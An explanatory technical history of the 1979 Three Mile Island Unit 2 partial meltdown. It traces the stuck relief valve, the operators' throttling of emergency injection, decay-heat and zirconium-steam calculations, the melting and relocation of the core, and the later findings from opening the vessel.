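# The Three Mile Island Accident of 28 March 1979: From Lost Feedwater to a Melted Core

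## What it takes to keep a shut-down reactor cool

On 28 March 1979, the Unit 2 reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant, near Middletown, Pennsylvania, partially melted down. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses U.S. reactors, still ranks the accident as the most serious at an American commercial nuclear plant. The small radioactive releases nevertheless had no detectable effect on the health of workers or the public, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*.

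The accident began at 4:00:37 a.m., when the main pumps feeding water to the plant's steam generators tripped, or shut down automatically. (Elapsed times below count from that moment.) The reactor tripped about ten seconds later, which stopped its chain reaction well before any fuel was damaged. The core melted over the following hours from the heat it kept producing after shutdown.

### The route the heat takes

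Unit 2 was a pressurized water reactor designed by Babcock & Wilcox and run by the utility Metropolitan Edison. *Three Mile Island and Multiple-Failure Accidents*, an article in Los Alamos Science, reports that the core held 177 fuel assemblies of 208 rods each. Each rod was a zirconium-alloy tube, called the cladding, about 12 feet long and filled with uranium dioxide pellets. The core contained about 93 tonnes of this fuel and released 2,772 megawatts of heat at full power, about a third of which the plant turned into electricity.

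Water carried the heat away in two separate circuits. In the sealed, pressurized primary system, four reactor coolant pumps drove water up through the core and out through two loops, called A and B. Each loop had its own steam generator, a tall vessel packed with thousands of thin tubes. Hot primary water ran down inside the tubes and boiled the secondary system's water outside them, so heat passed through the tube walls without the two waters mixing. The secondary steam spun the turbine and then entered the condenser, where pipes of cold water turned it back to liquid. The main feedwater pumps returned this liquid to the steam generators, and the cooling towers released the leftover heat to the air.

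If feedwater stops, the steam generators boil dry, and primary water then returns to the core nearly as hot as it left. The plant therefore had emergency feedwater, a standby supply with its own pumps that start when the main ones stop. The emergency feedwater lines also had block valves, which can shut off the flow.

The reactor coolant pumps also help cool the core, but under the right conditions it can be cooled without them. With the pumps off, hot water rises from the core, loses heat in the steam generators, becomes denser and sinks back. This natural circulation needs liquid around the whole loop, so a large enough pocket of steam at a high point can stop it.

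### Pressure and the water supply

Primary water has to be under high pressure to stay liquid far above its everyday boiling point. The pressure is normally 2,155 pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure (psig), or almost 150 atmospheres. It is maintained by the pressurizer, a tank connected by a pipe to one of the primary loops, which normally contains water in its lower part and steam above. Electric heaters boil a little of the water to raise the pressure, and a spray of cooler water condenses some of the steam to lower it. The steam also acts as a cushion. When the primary water warms and expands, it pushes up into the tank and compresses the steam, so the pressure rises gently. Filling the pressurizer completely with water, which operators call "going solid", removes this cushion. Liquid water hardly compresses, so a small change in temperature or volume can then change the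 pressure sharply.

The pilot-operated relief valve (PORV) sat on top of the pressurizer. It was designed to open when primary pressure climbed too high, release steam to a drain tank on the floor of the containment building, and close once the pressure had come down. On 28 March it stuck open. The operators could also stop the flow by closing a block valve in the same line.

Two more systems change the amount of water in the primary system. Letdown removes water at a controlled rate, either for purification or, as Los Alamos Science notes, to lower the pressure or the pressurizer's water level. High-pressure injection pumps water in, even while the primary pressure is still high. This water contains boron, which absorbs neutrons and so helps keep the chain reaction from restarting. Injection starts automatically when primary pressure falls to a set value, because falling pressure may mean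 a leak. If water leaks out faster than it is replaced, the result is a loss-of-coolant accident. Even a small leak will eventually empty the system if the operators hold back injection, and a high letdown flow will empty it sooner.

### Three rules and the heat that remains

The technical staff of the Kemeny Commission, which President Jimmy Carter appointed to investigate the accident, reduced protecting a reactor core to three rules: stop the chain reaction, keep water over the core, and remove the heat. Control rods stop the chain reaction within seconds by dropping into the core and absorbing neutrons, and they did so at Unit 2. The work of keeping the core covered and removing its heat continues for days.

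The reason is decay heat. Fission splits uranium atoms into lighter ones, many of them radioactive, and these go on releasing energy as they decay, at a rate that no operator can alter. At the request of the Kemeny Commission, England and Wilson (1980), in *TMI-2 Decay Power*, calculated how much heat this came to in the Unit 2 core. They began with the energy that the products of a single fission release at a time *t* afterwards, which a sum of 23 decaying exponentials fits closely:

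$$f(t)=\sum_{i=1}^{23}\alpha_i e^{-\lambda_i t}$$

The terms with a large λ die out in seconds, and the ones with a small λ last for months or years. For fuel that has run at a steady rate for a time *T* before shutdown, adding up the contributions of all the earlier fissions gives

$$F(t,T)=\sum_{i=1}^{23}\frac{\alpha_i}{\lambda_i}\,e^{-\lambda_i t}\left(1-e^{-\lambda_i T}\right)$$

The heat therefore falls very fast at first, as the short-lived products decay, and then more and more slowly. England and Wilson applied the method to the reactor's running history, which they pieced together from Metropolitan Edison's monthly reports. They also added the smaller contribution of the actinides, heavy elements such as neptunium that form when uranium absorbs neutrons. The reactor had run at an almost constant 2,700 megawatts for its last 20 days.

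| Time since shutdown | Decay heat (megawatts) | Share of the power before shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 168 | 6.2% |
| 100 seconds | 86.0 | 3.2% |
| 1,000 seconds (about 17 minutes) | 52.8 | 2.0% |
| 1 hour | 35.6 | 1.3% |
| 2 hours | 28.4 | 1.1% |
| 5 hours | 21.4 | 0.8% |
| 20 hours | 13.9 | 0.5% |

The decay heat falls nearly fivefold in the first hour, but it drops by only about 40 percent over the next four hours, and about 13 megawatts remain after a day. At a pressure of about 1,000 pounds per square inch, turning a kilogram of water already at its boiling point into steam takes about 1.5 megajoules. If nothing else removed the heat, the 35.6 megawatts remaining one hour after shutdown, about one percent of the reactor's full power, would boil off around 24 kilograms of water every second, or 1.4 tonnes a minute.

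England and Wilson put the uncertainty of the fission-product heat, by far the larger part of the total, at 2 to 5 percent. The core was young, having run for the equivalent of only 96 days at full power, but this also matters little. In a memo to the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safeguards, *The Effect of Irradiation History on Core Decay Heat Production*, Stampelos (1979) compared it with a core at the end of a normal fuel cycle. The older core would have given off 37.3 megawatts after an hour instead of 35.6. The gap widens later, to 8.9 megawatts against 6.6 after 100 hours, but Stampelos judged the difference probably insignificant over the first hours and days.

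A bigger caveat is that the calculation assumes every radioactive product stays inside the fuel. Gases such as xenon and krypton, together with iodine and bromine, account for 22 to 28 percent of the fission-product heating during the first 20 hours, and England and Wilson expected most of them to escape wherever the cladding failed. The figures also leave out the heat that zirconium gives off when it reacts with very hot steam. They are dependable for intact fuel, but much less so for the heat in any one part of a damaged core.

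A reactor core can boil without overheating as long as fresh water replaces what boils away. A fuel rod under boiling water stays close to the water's temperature because the steam carries off the heat. Above the water line, a rod has only steam to cool it, and steam absorbs heat far less readily. The rod then heats up until it loses heat as fast as it produces it, or until something fails.

### When pressurized water boils

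Whether the primary water boils depends on both its pressure and its temperature. The higher the pressure, the hotter the water can get before it boils. Water at the boiling point for its pressure is said to be at saturation. During normal operation, the primary water averages about 582°F (306°C) at a pressure of 2,155 psig. According to standard steam tables, water at that pressure boils near 647°F, so the primary water stays liquid with a margin of about 65°F. If the pressure falls to 1,340 psig, the boiling point drops to about 582°F, and the water can boil without getting any hotter.

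An open relief valve can therefore start the primary water boiling without raising its temperature. Neither the temperature nor the pressure reading alone shows that the water is boiling, so operators have to compare both with a steam table. The control room at Unit 2 had no instrument that did this for them.

The reactor had no gauge for the water level in the core, which Los Alamos Science counts as a major factor in the escalation of the accident. The operators relied instead on the water level in the pressurizer, which misled them.

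### How investigators know what happened

We can reconstruct the morning in detail partly because a recorder called a reactimeter happened to be still connected. Babcock & Wilcox had brought it in for tests during the plant's start-up. It logged 24 channels of plant data every three seconds, which gives a nearly continuous trace of quantities such as primary pressure. The record covers only the channels that somebody had chosen to wire up, for purposes unrelated to an accident.

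The other records are less complete. Pens drew strip charts on slowly moving paper, so events a few seconds apart can merge into one mark. The control-room computer printed alarms one line at a time, and when hundreds arrived together, the printer fell more than two hours behind. It also jammed at one point, and information was permanently lost. The operators' memories fill some of the gaps, but people under such pressure do not note the time of every action.

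Even the good data needed checking. The *Data Integrity Review of Three Mile Island Unit 2 Hydrogen Burn Data* examined readings from around the time hydrogen burned in the containment building on the afternoon of the accident. It compared the reactimeter's record with strip charts and alarm printouts, and had to deal with shifts in the recorder's zero point. Under a program that the Department of Energy began in 2012, the Idaho National Laboratory reviewed the earlier work on which sensors had survived the radiation, humidity, heat and pressure, and which readings were usable.

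When the Los Alamos team modeled the first three hours of the accident with a computer program called TRAC, it had no complete record of the flow through high-pressure injection or letdown, both of which it needed to track the water in the primary system. The team assumed that letdown exceeded injection by about 2.7 kilograms a second between 10 and 140 minutes, which removes some 21 tonnes of water in addition to what left through the relief valve. The model matched the recorded pressure, temperature and pressurizer level well, which is the main reason to trust its fuel results. There is no complete set of measured fuel temperatures to compare them with, because the thermocouples covered only the range expected in normal operation.

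Other analysts estimated the water level from instruments that were never meant to measure it. Water blocks neutrons, so as the level around the core falls, more of them reach detectors outside the reactor vessel. The Nuclear Safety Analysis Center (NSAC), run by the electricity industry's research organization, EPRI, used such neutron readings to calculate a water level. Its curve and the one from TRAC follow similar trends, and since the two methods have little in common, the agreement gives some support to both. EPRI's *TMI-2 accident*, a later study of how the core heated up, also draws on indirect readings of this sort, along with plant data and measurements from after the accident.

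Most of what follows comes from four sources. The Kemeny Commission took testimony from the operators, their managers and the regulators, and reported in October 1979. The NRC's own special inquiry, led by the Washington lawyer Mitchell Rogovin, published its findings in January 1980. NSAC-1, the industry's engineering account, is a detailed sequence of events that NSAC issued in 1979 and revised in 1980. EPRI Journal (1980) retold the accident for a wider readership with the help of NSAC's staff.

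All three investigations finished before anyone had seen the core. When the Los Alamos article appeared, about two years after the accident, it was still unclear whether any fuel had melted or only the cladding. Later examinations of the core and vessel settled the question. Crews lifted the head off the reactor vessel in 1984, drilled samples out of the core in 1986 and afterwards cut pieces of steel from the vessel's bottom. EPRI's *The Cleanup of Three Mile Island Unit 2* (1990), a technical history of those years, includes an estimate of where the core material ended up.

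## Why the operators cut the water supply to a leaking reactor

By 4:02 a.m., two minutes after the feedwater pumps tripped, primary pressure had fallen to 1,640 psig and high-pressure injection started automatically. Its pumps forced about 1,000 gallons a minute of cold, borated water into a system that was losing steam through the stuck-open relief valve. The valve had opened seconds after the feedwater pumps tripped, when the loss of cooling raised primary pressure, and it had then failed to close. The crew believed it had shut, because a light on the control panel had gone out, but the light showed only that the electric power that opened the valve was off. At 4:05:15, 4 minutes 38 seconds into the accident, an operator stopped one injection pump and throttled the flow from the other. The crew then raised letdown to about 160 gallons a minute.

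The operators cut the injection flow because the water level in the pressurizer was climbing quickly. The President's Commission, chaired by John Kemeny, put the reduced flow at less than 100 gallons a minute. At those settings, letdown alone removed more water than injection supplied, even without counting losses through the relief valve. The Commission found that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the crew had not throttled injection.

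### A rising level in a system that was losing water

In Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *an extremely small malfunction and then something terrible happened* (1979), Kemeny said operators learn that a high enough pressurizer level means there is enough water, and that a level that is too low means the system needs more. This rule works as long as liquid fills the rest of the primary system, because the pressurizer then holds the only free water surface and its level reflects any gain or loss of water. Once steam collects anywhere else in the system, the level no longer measures the total amount of water.

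The water level in the pressurizer was already rising before the primary water reached saturation. The emergency feedwater pumps had started, but the block valves in their lines were closed, so no water reached the steam generators. The generators had boiled dry, which left the primary water warming and expanding, and injection was adding more. The leak also raised the level, because steam escaping from the top of the pressurizer lowered the pressure there and drew water up from the loops below. A break in one of the large pipes would have drained the pressurizer instead, and the level and pressure would have dropped together.

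About 5.5 minutes into the accident, and 52 seconds after the operator throttled injection, the pressure fell to saturation and steam began to form in the loops. At these pressures, a kilogram of steam takes up about 15 to 20 times as much space as a kilogram of water. The loops are rigid steel and could not expand, so the steam pushed liquid out of them and up into the pressurizer.

A calculation with invented round numbers shows the effect. Suppose that 100 cubic feet of water leaves the system while 300 cubic feet of steam forms in the loops. The steam displaces 300 cubic feet of water into the pressurizer, and 100 cubic feet goes out through the leak:

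$$\Delta V_{\text{pressurizer}}=V_{\text{steam in loops}}-V_{\text{water lost}}=300-100=200\ \text{cubic feet}$$

The pressurizer gains 200 cubic feet of water although the system as a whole has lost 100. (The sum ignores the 15 or 20 cubic feet of liquid that turned into the steam, which would shave the gain a little.)

The crew responded to the high water level in the pressurizer by reducing the injection of cold water and draining more through the letdown line, which also helped keep the level high. More cold water would have condensed steam and held the pressure up. Instead, the pressure stayed low, the coolant kept boiling, and the steam kept water in the pressurizer.

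The gauge seems to have worked. EG&G Idaho, a contractor at the federal laboratory in Idaho, later examined the pressurizer level record for the first 1,000 minutes because engineers had raised many questions about its validity. Three independent transmitters had measured the level from the difference in pressure between a high and a low point on the tank, which depends on the weight of the water between them. In experiments that simulated the accident, the level behaved very much as it had at Unit 2. So the pressurizer probably was as full as the operators thought, but they were wrong to assume that the reactor was full too.

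### How much water the reactor needed

In the first 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons escaped through the relief valve and letdown, or an average of 320 gallons a minute. This was over a third of what the primary system holds. Full injection would have supplied about three times as much water as was escaping, but the operators throttled it to under 100 gallons a minute, which left a shortfall of at least 220 gallons a minute.

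The leak would not have stayed at its average rate under full injection, because injection would have raised the pressure, and more water leaves through an open valve at higher pressure. But a margin of three to one leaves considerable room for that increase, and some of the loss was letdown, which the crew controlled.

Injection also removes heat. A flow of 1,000 gallons a minute is about 63 kilograms a second, and warming that much cold water to its boiling point at 1,000 pounds per square inch absorbs about 75 megawatts. The core's decay heat had dropped to about 53 megawatts by 17 minutes after shutdown, so from then on full injection could have absorbed all of it without any boiling. At 100 gallons a minute, warming the water and boiling all of it would have absorbed only about 17 megawatts. About eight minutes into the accident, the crew found the closed block valves in the emergency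 feedwater lines and opened them. The steam generators then removed much of the remaining heat, but only while the primary coolant kept circulating through them.

### The choice as the crew saw it

The operators' training had prepared them far better for the danger of putting in too much water than for the danger of putting in too little. If the system goes solid, meaning that water fills the pressurizer and leaves no room for steam, running injection pumps can open the safety valves within moments and force liquid through valves meant for steam. The plant's operating procedure prohibited filling the pressurizer completely except during pressure tests. Edward Frederick, the operator who cut the flow, told the President's Commission that the fast-rising pressurizer level had convinced him that too much water was going in and that the system would soon be solid.

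The procedure for a loss-of-coolant accident listed falling pressure and falling pressurizer level together as symptoms. At Unit 2 the pressure was falling but the level was rising, so the procedure gave the crew little reason to reconsider. They had never practiced that combination, because the Babcock & Wilcox simulator they trained on could not produce it. George Kunder, the unit's superintendent of technical support, reached the control room at about 4:50. He told the Commission that he had never seen the level go off the top of the scale with the pressure low.

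Other instruments gave evidence of a leak. The table lists each sign, its cause, and another event that could have produced a similar sign.

| Time (elapsed) | Sign | Cause on 28 March | Other possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 4:02 (2 minutes) | Low primary pressure | Steam escaping through the relief valve | Water shrinking as it cools after a reactor trip |
| 4:11 (about 11 minutes) | Alarm for high water in the containment sump | Overflow from the drain tank | A leak from some other system |
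| 4:15 (about 15 minutes) | Burst disc on the drain tank | Steam and water still entering from the relief valve | Over-pressure from an earlier discharge |
| After 4:15 | Rising temperature and pressure in the containment building | Steam escaping from the drain tank | A leaking secondary steam pipe |
| 4:20 (about 20 minutes) | Rising neutron counts | Steam bubbles in the water, which let more neutrons reach the detectors | A chain reaction starting again |

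The crew noticed several of these signs and acted on them one at a time. They turned on fans and coolers when the containment building heated up. When Frederick learned that the sump held more than six feet of water, he recommended stopping the pumps that were emptying it, because he did not know where the water came from and it might be radioactive. The crew stopped the pumps at about 4:39. They also had high temperature readings from the relief valve's outlet pipe, which they attributed to leakage from before the accident and to the valve's opening in the first seconds, after which they believed it had shut.

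The control room made it hard to put the evidence together. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and nothing separated the urgent ones from the trivial. "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel," Craig Faust, the other control-room operator, said afterwards. The drain tank's gauges, which could have led the crew to the relief valve, were on the back of the control panel, where no one working at the front could see them.

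The low pressure was hard to reconcile with the belief that the system was filling up. If injection had been overfilling it, the shrinking steam cushion should have pushed the pressure up. Instead, the pressure was falling while the temperature held roughly steady, which the President's Commission concluded should have alerted the operators to a loss-of-coolant accident. A steam table would have confirmed that the water was at its boiling point. But the pressure and level readings disagreed, and the operators' training had taught them to go by the level.

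### The same error at Davis-Besse

Another crew had made the same choice 18 months earlier. On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a Babcock & Wilcox plant in Ohio. Pressure fell and injection started. The pressurizer level then rose, and the operators stopped injection. After about 20 minutes they realized that the valve was open and closed the block valve in its line. The reactor had been at only 9 percent of full power, so there was little decay heat to remove, and the fuel was not damaged.

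Joseph Kelly, a Babcock & Wilcox engineer who looked into the Davis-Besse event, wrote a memo in November 1977 asking whether the company should give its customers clearer guidance on when to stop injection. A colleague, Frank Walters, replied that the Davis-Besse operators had responded correctly, given their training. He assumed, as operators were taught, that pressure and pressurizer level would move in the same direction in a loss-of-coolant accident, although they had not done so at Davis-Besse.

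Bert Dunn, who managed the company's analysis of emergency core cooling, warned in February 1978 that the same mistake at full power could well have uncovered the core and damaged the fuel. He wanted operators to leave injection running until pressure and temperature together showed that the water was safely below its boiling point. The department that dealt with customers held up this advice because it worried that following it might cause plants to go solid, the same fear that later led Frederick to throttle injection. In August 1978 one of the department's managers, Donald Hallman, put the question to Bruce Karrasch, whose group was supposed to settle such technical matters. Karrasch treated it as routine, and by the time of the accident the company had not sent out the new instruction that might have stopped Frederick.

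Two other warnings came from outside the company. Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, had studied how small leaks would behave in Babcock & Wilcox plants. The pipe joining the pressurizer to the loops dips before it rises, and Michelson saw that this bend could hold water up in the pressurizer while the rest of the system drained. An operator might then see an adequate water level and stop injection too early. Babcock & Wilcox received his analysis in the spring of 1978. James Creswell, an NRC inspector, had been pressing his own agency about Davis-Besse for months. He got a meeting with two of the NRC's commissioners on 22 March 1979, six days before the accident.

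These warnings are evidence that the error at Three Mile Island was not a personal lapse. A crew at another company had already made the same error, and at least two engineers had worked out on paper why others might repeat it. The warnings do not show that a new instruction would have reached every control room, or that every crew would have followed it under pressure, but Dunn's test relied on readings that Frederick had in front of him.

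### Why the crew stopped the coolant pumps

With injection throttled, the primary system kept losing water and filling with steam. The four reactor coolant pumps were built to move liquid. As more steam reached them, the alternation between dense water and light vapor made them vibrate, and soon after 5 a.m. they were shaking badly. The operators feared that the vibration would wreck the pumps or break the piping around them, which would have opened a much larger leak. As their training called for, they stopped the two pumps in loop B at 5:14 (73 minutes) and the two in loop A at 5:41 (100 minutes).

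Until then, the pumps had kept the core cool despite the lost water. They mixed the steam and remaining liquid into a froth and drove it up through the fuel. Enough liquid touched the full length of the rods to carry their heat away by boiling, which kept the rods close to the temperature of the water. The mixture also carried heat to the steam generators.

When the last pumps stopped, the mixture of steam and water separated. Water settled in the lower parts of the system, and steam gathered at the top, including in the high bends of the pipes leading to the steam generators. The crew expected natural circulation to take over, but the steam in those bends blocked it. The water left in the vessel began to boil away and would soon fall below the top of the core.

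Leaving the pumps on would have been risky. Running pumps can hide a shortage of water, and if they fail later, less liquid is left to settle around the fuel. In July 1979 the NRC told operators of Babcock & Wilcox plants to stop their coolant pumps promptly whenever low pressure set off both a reactor trip and injection. That instruction depends on injection staying on. At Unit 2, the operators shut off the pumps after more than an hour and a half of leakage, while injection was still throttled.

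Later analysis found that the crew could still have prevented serious damage by isolating the relief valve and restoring the pressure as late as 100 minutes into the accident. They could have done this with the block valve in the relief line and the injection pumps. At 1,000 gallons a minute, replacing the roughly 32,000 gallons that had escaped would have taken about half an hour, and the cold water would have begun condensing steam immediately. The relief valve stayed open to the drain tank until the crew closed the block valve at 2 hours 22 minutes, about 40 minutes too late for this remedy.

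### The dispute over operator error

The case against the operators is that the emergency system worked and they reduced its flow. The NRC's Office of Inspection and Enforcement stressed this in its August 1979 investigation. The President's Commission agreed about the immediate cause, calling inappropriate operator action the major factor that turned a minor incident into a serious accident. It also blamed poor training, unclear procedures, the design of the control room and the failure to learn from earlier incidents. The Commission judged that these deficiencies made an accident like this one "eventually inevitable".

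The Rogovin inquiry went further in the crew's defense. It hired human-factors specialists from the Essex Corporation, who concluded that the errors came from the equipment, the way it presented information, the procedures and the training, not from any deficiency in the operators themselves. Rogovin's report identified management, rather than hardware, as the main weakness in reactor safety.

Atomic Insights' *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* accepts that the accident would have been minor if the operators had not cut injection, but argues that training and bad procedural guidance had told them to cut it in response to the symptoms they saw. It also claims that investigators understood this at the time and chose not to pursue it. That claim is hard to reconcile with the published findings of the President's Commission, which said that operators "were conditioned to maintain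 the specified water level in the pressurizer".

Training explains the operators' actions in the first few minutes better than it explains why they kept the flow low for the next hour and a half. When Frederick throttled injection at 4 minutes 38 seconds, the pressurizer level was rising fast, the sump alarm had not yet sounded and the primary water had not reached saturation. Afterward, the pressure remained low, water collected in the building and the pumps began to shake. The crew had time by then to question their first reading of the plant, but failed to do so.

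The failure is hard to blame on one inattentive shift. The President's Commission found that the plant's managers and engineers who came to help also had difficulty analyzing events. Kunder arrived almost an hour before the last coolant pumps stopped and had not been through the strain of the first alarms, but he too was puzzled by the combination of high level and low pressure.

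## From an uncovered core to molten fuel and restored cooling

When the last two coolant pumps stopped at 5:41 a.m., 100 minutes into the accident, the water left in the reactor vessel still covered the core. The water boiled away faster than the throttled injection replaced it, and the level soon dropped below the top of the fuel.

The core began to uncover between 114 and 120 minutes into the accident, or about 5:55 to 6:01 a.m., according to *TMI-2*, the Idaho National Laboratory's review of the plant's sensors (Rempe and Knudson, 2013). Some other reconstructions give 113 minutes. By about 140 minutes, the water had fallen to the middle of the core.

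These times come mainly from the rising counts on the neutron detectors outside the vessel. Converting the counts into a water level takes some guesswork, because the result depends on how much neutron-absorbing boron the analyst assumes was in the water. Thermometers on the pipes leaving the reactor gave separate evidence. At about the same time, the temperature in these pipes began to climb past the boiling point, and it later went above 620°F, the top of the recorded range. Steam rising from boiling water is no hotter than the water, so the steam leaving the core could get that hot only by flowing past uncovered fuel.

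A rough heat balance explains why the water level fell. Takanami, Nishida and colleagues at Japan's Institute of Nuclear Safety System modeled this stage in *Evaluation on Reactor Core Degradation and Relocation at Severe Accident* (2025). They assumed that 8 kilograms of water a second reached the core until the crew isolated the relief valve, and 3 kilograms a second after that. Warming and boiling 8 kilograms of cold water a second absorbs about 22 megawatts, and the core was giving off about 28. As the level fell, less fuel remained underwater to boil the water, so the drop slowed, but there was also less steam to cool the fuel above.

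### The leak stops and the core keeps heating

At 6:22 a.m., 2 hours 22 minutes into the accident, the crew closed the block valve in the relief valve's line. Frederick told the President's Commission in one account that a supervisor arriving for the next shift had suggested it, and in another that the operators could think of nothing else to try.

Closing the valve stopped the leak and the pressure began to rise, but this did not replace the lost water. The crew did not restore full injection for almost another hour, and by then the upper half of the core was surrounded by steam.

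Warming the fuel and cladding by one degree Celsius takes about 35 megajoules. Without any cooling, the decay heat at that hour would have raised their temperature by about 45°C a minute, from 280°C to 1,200°C in about 20 minutes. Steam carried away some of the heat, so the temperature actually rose more slowly at first.

The cladding failed before anything melted. Each rod held gas under pressure, and the pressure outside had dropped far below normal. As the zirconium alloy softened, the tubes swelled and burst, releasing the radioactive gases inside. Radiation in the containment building rose sharply at about 140 minutes, just before the crew closed the block valve, which is consistent with the cladding failing at this stage.

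Signals from small neutron detectors inside the core point to a further temperature rise between 150 and 165 minutes. These detectors also produce a current when they overheat, and analysts later concluded from this current that temperatures had probably reached 1,077°C. Around this point the cladding became an important source of heat.

### Zirconium, steam and hydrogen

Hot zirconium takes oxygen from steam and leaves hydrogen:

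$$\mathrm{Zr}+2\,\mathrm{H_2O}\rightarrow\mathrm{ZrO_2}+2\,\mathrm{H_2}+\text{heat}$$

At normal operating temperatures the reaction is negligible. When steam is plentiful, safety analysts usually describe its speed with a law of the form

$$w^2=K_0\,e^{-E/RT}\,t$$

where *w* is the amount of metal reacted per unit of surface, *t* is the time and *T* the absolute temperature. *K*₀ and *E* are constants measured in experiments, and *R* is the gas constant. At a fixed temperature the reaction slows down, because steam has to work through a thickening layer of oxide. But the exponential term grows quickly as the metal gets hotter, and the reaction heats the metal. Above roughly 1,200°C the second effect wins, and the temperature runs away until the steam or the metal gives out.

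Investigators in 1979 estimated how far this had gone from the amount of hydrogen. They arrived at 478 to 682 pound-moles. (A pound-mole of hydrogen weighs about two pounds.) If all the zirconium had reacted, it would have made 1,090 pound-moles, or about a tonne of gas. The share that reacted was therefore

$$\frac{478}{1090}\approx 44\%\qquad\text{to}\qquad\frac{682}{1090}\approx 63\%$$

Each pound-mole of hydrogen produced consumes half a pound-mole of zirconium, so 1,090 pound-moles of hydrogen correspond to about 22.5 tonnes of zirconium. Between 10 and 14 tonnes of this reacted, releasing 64 to 92 gigajoules at about 6.5 megajoules per kilogram. The core's decay heat at the time would have taken 40 minutes to an hour to supply as much energy, and the reaction released most of its heat in the part of the core that was already hottest.

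The estimate assigns all the hydrogen to zirconium, although hot steel also produces some. It is also a total for the whole core, so it does not show where the metal reacted or whether any fuel melted.

### How the fuel melted

The silver, indium and cadmium alloy in the control rods melts at about 800°C, so it probably ran down first. The zirconium cladding followed at about 1,900°C. The uranium dioxide fuel melts at around 2,850°C, but it could become liquid at lower temperatures because molten zirconium dissolves it, much as coffee dissolves sugar without melting it.

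This mixture trickled down between the rods and froze near the remaining water. More melt froze on top of it. By 174 minutes, a dense mass in the lower part of the core blocked the channels through which water would normally rise.

The blockage mattered more than the amount of melted metal suggests, because it was harder to cool than intact fuel rods. Water can reach all of a thin rod, but a large lump has little surface for its volume, and oxide conducts heat poorly. The inside therefore kept heating while the outside stayed solid, and a molten pool grew within a crust of the same material. Rempe and Knudson put the peak temperature at 2,800°C or more, hot enough for some of the fuel to melt outright.

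### Water returns, and the crust breaks

At 6:54 a.m., 174 minutes into the accident, the crew started one of the coolant pumps in loop B and ran it for about 19 minutes. The pump pushed a slug of water into the vessel, and the pressure rose sharply as the water flashed to steam. Thermocouples above the outer fuel assemblies registered cooling.

The fuel still standing in the upper core had become brittle from oxidation. The sudden cooling and the burst of steam may have shattered it into the rubble bed that cameras later showed. The fresh steam probably also fed the zirconium reaction, so the pump may have cooled some of the core while heating other parts.

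By then, radiation alarms were going off around the plant. The shift supervisor declared a site emergency at 6:56 a.m., and Gary Miller, the station manager, declared a general emergency at 7:24.

At about 7:20, 200 minutes into the accident, the crew turned high-pressure injection back on and ran it for 17 minutes. The vessel was full again by about 7:28, but the water could not get into the solidified mass, and the molten pool inside continued to heat up. On the earlier account of the accident, in which the core was damaged because it was dry, refilling the vessel should have stopped the melting.

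At 224 minutes, about 7:45 a.m., the crust gave way near the top of the molten pool, on the southeast side. Molten material escaped sideways through the steel plates around the core, then ran down through the core's support structure to the bottom of the vessel. The flow took about two minutes. The main reason for confidence in the timing is that four measurements rose together: primary pressure, the temperature in the pipes returning water to the reactor, the neutron count outside the vessel and the signals from the detectors inside it. Smaller rises in the neutron count over the next 11 hours or so suggest that a little more material may have followed.

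Nobody in the control room knew that any of this had happened.

### The long way back to steady cooling

That morning Miller asked for core temperatures. The thermocouples above the fuel fed a computer that printed question marks for anything over 700°F, so technicians measured the voltages by hand. Some readings were implausibly low, and others were as high as 2,580°F (1,416°C). Ivan Porter, the instrument engineer, told Miller that he did not trust the readings, and no one acted on them.

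Porter had better reason to doubt the readings than he could have known. Heat had destroyed the sheaths of many of these thermocouples and let their wires join at a new point, so they measured the temperature there instead of at the core exit. But this does not happen in a healthy reactor, and a reading of 2,580°F more than three hours after shutdown should have been alarming wherever it came from.

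From about 8:26 a.m. (4 hours 25 minutes into the accident), the crew kept injection running. They first held the pressure high to condense the steam in the loops. This failed, in part because much of the gas was hydrogen, which does not condense. At about 11:38 they opened the relief line to lower the pressure instead. They hoped the core flood tanks, which hold water under compressed nitrogen, would then empty into the vessel by themselves, and that they could afterward use the plant's low-pressure cooling system. The pressure never fell far enough, so only a little water came in from the tanks. The open line also carried hydrogen into the containment building.

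At 1:50 p.m., 9 hours 49 minutes into the accident, the hydrogen burned. Pressure in the building jumped to 28 pounds per square inch, about half what it was designed to withstand. People in the control room thought the spike on the chart was an instrument fault. The building's thermometers recorded a peak of only 93°C, but they took readings too far apart to catch a short burn. Analysts calculated from the pressure that the gas had reached about 650°C.

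Later in the afternoon the crew abandoned the low-pressure approach and began raising the pressure again. After a brief test run, they started a coolant pump in loop A at 7:50 p.m. (15 hours 49 minutes). The pump kept running, and water once more carried heat steadily from the core to a steam generator.

### Opening the vessel

Investigators in 1979 inferred the state of the core from hydrogen, escaped radioactivity and neutron readings. They expected burst cladding, melted control-rod alloy and hot fuel that had shattered when the water came back. They saw no sign that the fuel had melted on a large scale.

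This was a reasonable reading of the evidence, but the evidence was inconclusive. A reacting core can produce the same amount of hydrogen whether it stays standing or collapses. A crust also sealed off the molten pool, so the pool had little contact with the water that carried evidence out of the vessel.

The first cameras entered the vessel in July 1982 and revealed far more damage than anyone had expected, according to Winston (2022), an engineer at the Idaho National Laboratory. They showed a cavity where the top of the core should have been, with loose rubble beneath it. After workers removed the vessel head in July 1984, cameras reached the bottom of the vessel and found debris there too. Drilling through the core in 1986 brought up samples of the solidified pool, beneath which the stubs of fuel assemblies were still standing.

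From these surveys and the later removal of the fuel, analysts worked out where the core material had gone. Rempe and Knudson give these shares:

| Where the material ended up | Share of the core |
|---|---|
| Damaged fuel assemblies and stubs, still standing | 33% |
| Loose debris below the cavity, part of it once molten | 20% |
| Once-molten material still within the core | 25% |
| Once-molten material in the space around the core | 3% |
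| Once-molten material in the core's support structure | 4% |
| Once-molten material in the bottom of the vessel | 15% |

The once-molten rows add up to 47 percent. World Nuclear Association's *Three Mile Island Accident* gives the more common figure of at least 45 percent, or 62 tonnes, with 19 tonnes in the bottom of the vessel. These are percentages of the whole core, about 140 tonnes including cladding, control rods and steel, not of the 93 tonnes of fuel alone. Both totals are minimums because some of the loose debris had also melted.

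Laboratory work for the NRC showed that most of the debris at the bottom of the reactor vessel was a uniform oxide of uranium and zirconium, so the fuel and cladding had mixed thoroughly as a liquid before they fell. The laboratories had only about 7 kilograms of the 19 tonnes of debris and knew only which quadrant of the vessel each piece came from, but the samples were very similar.

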